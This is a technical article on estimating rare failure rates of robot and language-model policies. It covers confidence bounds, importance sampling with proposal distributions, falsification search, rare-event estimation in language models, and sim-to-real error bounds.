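If a tester runs each scene twice, policy A fails both times in one scene out of 10,000, and policy B in one out of 100. A design that needs fewer runs tries many scenes once and repeats only those in which the robot failed. In 1,000 scenes, either policy would fail about ten times. If the tester then ran each of those ten scenes 20 more times, policy A would fail in about two of the 200 repeats and policy B in all 200. The estimate of μ should use only the first run of each scene, because the repeated scenes were chosen because the robot failed in them.

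Simulators can also add randomness, and repeating a scene with the policy's noise held fixed shows how much of the variation comes from the simulator. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran each policy three times from the same 2,000 LIBERO starting states. They attribute the differences between repeats to the simulator, so these runs do not isolate the effect of the policy's draws. They computed confidence intervals by resampling scenes, because 6,000 runs from 2,000 starts contain less information than 6,000 runs from 6,000 different starts.

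### What a clean test proves

If a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial takes a minute, that is 500 hours of testing.

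A similar bound applies when failures do occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest failure rate at which k or fewer failures in n trials would still have a probability of at least 5%. For rare failures, this gives:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
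|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

Most of the tests described so far are far too small for such claims. The PACS filter had no violations in 30 real runs of each task, which only bounds its violation rate on any one task below 9.5%. A good policy can also fail a strict test by bad luck. A policy with a true failure rate of one in 30,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

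He and colleagues faced this problem with a simulated four-legged robot walking over random bumps and dips. A run counted as a failure if the robot fell, hit its body or thighs hard, got stuck or ran out of time. The failure rate was about 0.00036, so plain testing would take about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and about 280,000 to see 100, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Here the terrain was random and the policy came from reinforcement learning, but the arithmetic would be the same for unsafe draws from a generative policy.

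### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes unsafe events more common during the test, then corrects for the change. Let π(a) be the probability that the policy draws action a, and let f(a) be 1 if the action is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The tester draws actions from another distribution q, called the proposal:

μ = Σ π(a) f(a) = Σ q(a) · [π(a)/q(a)] · f(a)

Each unsafe draw from q therefore counts as π(a)/q(a) failures instead of one. The average of these weighted failures over all draws equals μ in expectation, as long as q can produce every unsafe action that π can.

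In the obstacle example, the policy hits the shelf in 1% of draws. A proposal that hits it in 50% of draws gives each hit a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 100 draws contain 50 hits, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/100 = 0.01. The standard error is 0.001, compared with about 0.01 for 100 draws from the policy itself. Sampling the policy directly would take 9,900 draws to be equally precise.

He and colleagues used this method to choose terrain. They trained a small network to score the risk of 10,000 combinations of bump position, width and height, and selected risky combinations more often. They tested the original policy in about 120,000 runs. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs. In a matched comparison with an improved policy, the original policy failed in at least 681 runs.

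#### A proposal that misses an unsafe mode

Suppose the policy also drives into a cabinet at −3 in 1% of draws, so the true unsafe rate is 2%. The tester knows only about the shelf and uses a proposal that samples the shelf in half of its draws but the cabinet in only 1 of every 10,000.

In a test with 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that the robot never reaches the cabinet. The estimate is then about 1%, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 0.03 percentage points. In most of the remaining tests, the robot reaches the cabinet once. That draw has a weight of 0.01/0.0001 = 100, which raises the estimate to about 11%. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test usually gives an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. If the proposal never sent the robot to the cabinet, every estimate would omit that risk.

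Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate from N draws into two parts:

Var = (μ²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the probability that the proposal produces an unsafe event, and D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the proposal changes the relative frequencies of different unsafe events. With only the shelf, r is 0.5 and D is 0. Adding the cabinet hardly changes r but raises D to about 1,250. This makes the variance about 51 times that of plain testing, although about half the draws still produce an unsafe event.

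The weights seen in a test may not reveal this. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few draws have much larger weights than the rest. If the robot never reaches the cabinet during the test, all the failures seen have the same weight and the check gives a perfect result.

#### Keeping some ordinary draws

A defensive mixture protects against a missed mode by drawing a fraction 1 − α of the samples from the original distribution:

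q = α · (targeted distribution) + (1 − α) · π

No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). If α = 0.5 and the targeted half of the draws always goes to the shelf, the proposal reaches the cabinet in 0.5% of draws, so the chance that 1,000 draws all miss it is less than 1%. The variance is about the same as in plain testing, because only the ordinary half can reach the cabinet.

The mixture has to cover complete runs, with the tester choosing between targeted and ordinary sampling once per run. This keeps the limit on the weights at 2, provided that each weight uses the mixture probability of the whole run. If the tester chose again at each of 20 decisions, the weights would multiply and could reach 2²⁰, about a million.

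Dietrich and colleagues derive a confidence bound for such tests. With confidence 1 − β, the true rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where Z is the weighted estimate, V the sample variance of the weighted failures and W the largest possible weight. At 95% confidence and W = 2, the last term alone is about 17/N. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take at least 172,000 runs, almost six times as many as a clean plain test. In their simulation of a car braking behind another, the bound approached the true rate roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for plain testing, so its advantage grows with the size of the test.

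Unequal weights are a particular problem on real robots. He et al. tested a robot arm that put a banana on a plate. They ran 50 trials with risky object positions over-represented, which gave an effective sample size of 12.4. They estimated that the original policy failed 11.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

### Finding failures without estimating their frequency

Falsification methods search for one example that breaks a rule. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DiffTilt. It trains a diffusion model on pairs of control inputs and the resulting vehicle motions, then repeats three steps:

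1. Train a network S on earlier simulations to give higher scores to runs closer to failure.
2. Use the gradient of S to guide the diffusion model towards the distribution p · exp(βS), where p is the model's original distribution.
3. Simulate one of the resulting inputs, and stop if it causes a failure.

If every failure scores at least m above every safe run and μ is the original failure rate, the tilted distribution produces a failure with probability at least

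1 / (1 + ((1 − μ)/μ) · exp(−βm))

With μ = 0.0001 and βm = 10, this is 69%. Real scores rarely separate failures from safe runs so cleanly, but the tilt still helps if failures tend to score higher.

Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, an established falsification method. In one test with five simulated cars that had to keep a minimum distance, both methods found a violation in all ten attempts, but DiffTilt needed 10 to 18 simulations on average and FReaK about 110. However, on three of ten rules for an automatic gearbox, DiffTilt never found a violation, while FReaK always did, after an average of 2 to 9 simulations.

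The gearbox results show why an unsuccessful search does not give an upper bound on the failure rate. A quick success doesn't reveal the rate either, because the search changes the distribution being sampled. Finding a failure in ten simulations would be compatible with a rate of one in 100 or one in a billion. Importance weights could correct for the change if the tester knew the exact distribution of the guided samples, but DiffTilt, like most gradient guidance, only approximates the tilted distribution.

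*Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) applies a similar search to the policy itself. The method looks for useful new behaviour among rare action chunks that the policy can still plausibly produce. It uses the size of the learned score as a sign of rarity and steers a population of samples towards a chosen level. The tests ranked each chunk by its distance from ordinary samples for the same starting state, and counted those between the 90th and 98.5th percentiles as rare but plausible. These made up 59% of the method's output, compared with 5% for ordinary sampling.

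The same search could suggest unsafe modes that a tester has overlooked, but rare actions are often harmless. The search's upper limit could also exclude the modes that matter most for safety, because a mode that the policy samples once in 10,000 draws may lie beyond the 98.5th percentile. The tester could include any unsafe modes that the search finds in a proposal distribution, along with ordinary draws from the policy to reveal unsafe modes that the search missed.

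### Why likelihoods are hard to compute

Importance sampling requires the ratio π(a)/q(a). A language model calculates the probability of each token before choosing one, so the ratio for a whole text is a simple product. A flow policy calculates velocities instead. For an ideal continuous flow, the log-density of an action is

log π(a) = log N(z) − ∫ div v dt

where z is the noise that leads to a, N is the Gaussian density and div v, the divergence of the velocity, measures how fast nearby paths spread apart. Computing the divergence exactly for π0.5 means adding 1,024 derivatives at every sampling step. Random estimates are cheaper, but the weight uses the exponential of the result, so even an unbiased estimate of the integral gives a biased weight. The formula also describes the continuous flow, whereas a real policy takes a few discrete steps.

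When a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at each step, many denoising paths can lead to the same action, and the action's density is an integral over all of them. The tester can avoid this integral by weighting the path instead of the action. In the sampler that Khandait and colleagues describe, each step draws from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the probability ratio for a whole path is a product of Gaussian ratios. The estimate of μ remains unbiased, although path weights vary at least as much as action weights.

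For a flow policy, the tester can leave the network alone and change only the initial noise. The unsafe rate is then the probability of drawing noise that leads to an unsafe action. If the proposal is a Gaussian shifted by a vector m, the weight is

w(z) = exp(−m·z + ‖m‖²/2)

In the one-dimensional obstacle example, the policy hits the shelf when the noise exceeds 2.33. Shifting the Gaussian's mean to 2.33 makes half the draws hit the shelf and cuts the number of draws needed for a given precision by a factor of about 37.

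The larger the noise vector, the less each number in it can be shifted. Shifting each of π0.5's 1,024 noise numbers by only 0.1 makes ‖m‖² 10.24 and raises the average squared weight from 1 to e^10.24, or about 28,000. If every chunk in a run uses the same shift, these exponents add across chunks. A practical proposal has to shift the noise along a few directions that cause failures and leave the others almost unchanged.

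### Rare events in language models

Yang and colleagues recently estimated event rates as low as one in a billion for language models. They fix a prompt and estimate how often the model's own random choices produce a specified event. This corresponds to estimating p(s) in a single scene. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, creates the proposal by changing the model's weights:

1. Sample a batch of texts from the current proposal, which starts as a copy of the original model.
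2. Adjust the proposal's weights to raise S − λR. Here S is a differentiable score that should rise as the event becomes more likely, and R measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.
3. Increase λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and otherwise reduce it.
4. After training, draw fresh texts from the proposal and weight them by the exact probability ratio.

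When the event is that a certain word appears, S is the average log-probability of that word at each position. The penalty R is meant to stop the proposal from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, chosen because direct estimates of D miss the events that the proposal rarely or never samples.

The tests cover 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events required a particular token (a word or part of a word) to appear in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Others required several tokens, or text that a classifier rated as profane. Yang and colleagues could check the single-token estimates by adding up the token's probability at each position before its first appearance. Every sampled text contributes to this sum, even if the token never appears.

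For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. To come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repeated tests on 50-token texts, it needed about 1,100 samples after training, while plain sampling needed 92 million. On Gemma-2 with ten-token texts, it needed about 1,400 samples and plain sampling needed about 135 million.

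With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two policies whose rates differ by half.

Training the proposal pays off only for rare events. This table gives results for three words that had to appear in order in a ten-token text, with the same factor-of-ten accuracy:

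| Event probability | Samples, plain | Samples, after training | Efficiency gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

For events with a probability of one in 10,000, plain sampling was still more efficient. Events in which three words could appear in any order were harder because the proposal distribution had to cover every order, and the largest gain for these events was 11-fold.

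The method can still miss a mode if the score S is low for that kind of failure, because the penalty R cannot bring it back. The tested events are also much easier to define than a real failure, such as an agent deleting important data. In that case, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as the delete command, as the score. The search would then also produce harmless attempts, but it should not leave out any harmful ones.

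### Adapting the method to continuous actions

A robot version would need a proposal with exact weights. Getting them after fine-tuning a flow policy's velocity network would take a lot of computation. A second network could instead set the mean of the noise based on the observation, much like the networks Wagenmaker and colleagues use to choose noise. If this network shifts a standard Gaussian by m, the weight has the simple form above and the Kullback–Leibler penalty is ‖m‖²/2.

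The score could be how deeply a planned movement enters an obstacle, with gradients computed through all the sampling steps. It has to rise for every kind of failure that matters. A score based only on the shelf would repeat the missed-mode problem, so the tester might train one proposal for each known danger and mix them with ordinary draws. Slips and dropped objects are harder to score because they depend on contact forces that the action alone does not determine. A runtime failure detector's score could serve as a rough signal for them.

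Training a proposal could take as many simulations as it saves. For the single-token events, Yang and colleagues used 38,400 sampled texts to train each proposal. If a robot version needed as many full simulations, training would take more of them than the 30,000 trials without an unsafe action that establish a rate below one in 10,000. A score that needs only the planned action chunk would avoid most of those simulations.

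Developers would also need known failure rates to check the estimates against. For language models, these could be obtained using token probabilities, which flow policies do not provide. The obstacle example and other artificial distributions have known rates, so they would be a sensible first test. If a simulated robot has a failure rate of one in a million, measuring that rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 million runs.

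### Spending a test budget on the worst outcomes

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed number of tests to estimate CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. The method assumes that the tester can start from any state and action and sample what happens next without running the whole task.

For each state-action pair g, the method calculates how much one sampled outcome would change the CVaR estimate. Let σ_g be the standard deviation of that change and n_g the number of samples from that pair. The mean squared error of the estimate is approximately Σ σ_g²/n_g. For a fixed total number of samples, this is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. For two pairs with σ values of 9 and 1, splitting 1,000 samples equally gives an error of 0.164, while splitting them 900 to 100 reduces it to 0.10.

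The σ values are unknown at first, so the method estimates them from a small pilot test and then draws fresh samples for the final estimate. If the pilot misses a rare disaster, the step that causes it can get too few samples. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also test an anchored version, which averages the calculated shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each state. On CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff, the basic version's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of steps.

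They also prove that if the probability of any loss is smaller than the chosen worst fraction, the CVaR estimate is proportional to the ordinary average. The shelf meets this condition at the 5% level, so the best allocation for the average cost is also the best for CVaR.

The method requires a finite list of states and actions, which a robot with cameras and continuous movements does not have. A tester can still apply the allocation rule to groups of scenes. Suppose 90% of scenes are open, with a failure rate of one in 10,000, and 10% are cluttered, with a rate of one in 100. The best allocation for estimating the overall failure rate gives slightly more than half the runs to cluttered scenes. It needs about a third as many runs as testing scenes at their natural frequency.

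### Simulated and real failure rates

Large test budgets are usually affordable only in simulation, and a precise simulated rate can still be wrong for the real robot. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) describes a way to allow for this. It considers every distribution of robot states within a chosen divergence k of the simulated one and calculates the worst expected performance. For a simulated failure rate μ, the worst case is

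μ + √(kμ(1 − μ))

With k = 0.01, a failure rate of 10% in simulation could be as high as 13% in reality. A simulated rate of one in 10,000 could be as high as 11 in 10,000, and a rate of one in a billion could be as high as about one in 316,000. A small mismatch can multiply the rate of a rare failure by thousands while hardly changing the rate of a common one.

The formula cannot give a real failure rate because the tester does not know k. Khor and Weng use the worst case to rank walking policies before trying them on a robot. But for failure rates below one half, the worst case rises with μ, so it ranks policies in the same order as the simulator. It could change the order only for other measures, such as rewards with many possible values.

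Real trials can check a simulator's predicted failure rate where failures are common. If the simulator predicts a failure rate of 10% in a cluttered scene and the true rate is 20%, about 85 real trials have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the same chance of distinguishing a failure rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000, about 99,000 trials would be needed. Agreement in cluttered scenes would not show that the simulator also reproduces the rare failures.

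Importance sampling on the noise can also work on a real robot. The computer draws the noise, so the tester knows the weights exactly even if the simulator is wrong. A proposal developed in simulation could make a suspected unsafe mode common enough to measure in a few hundred real trials, with soft obstacles and no people nearby. If the real camera images move the boundaries between the modes, the proposal becomes less efficient, but the ordinary draws in the mixture keep the weights bounded. Unsafe modes that were not found in simulation would appear only at their natural rate among those ordinary draws.
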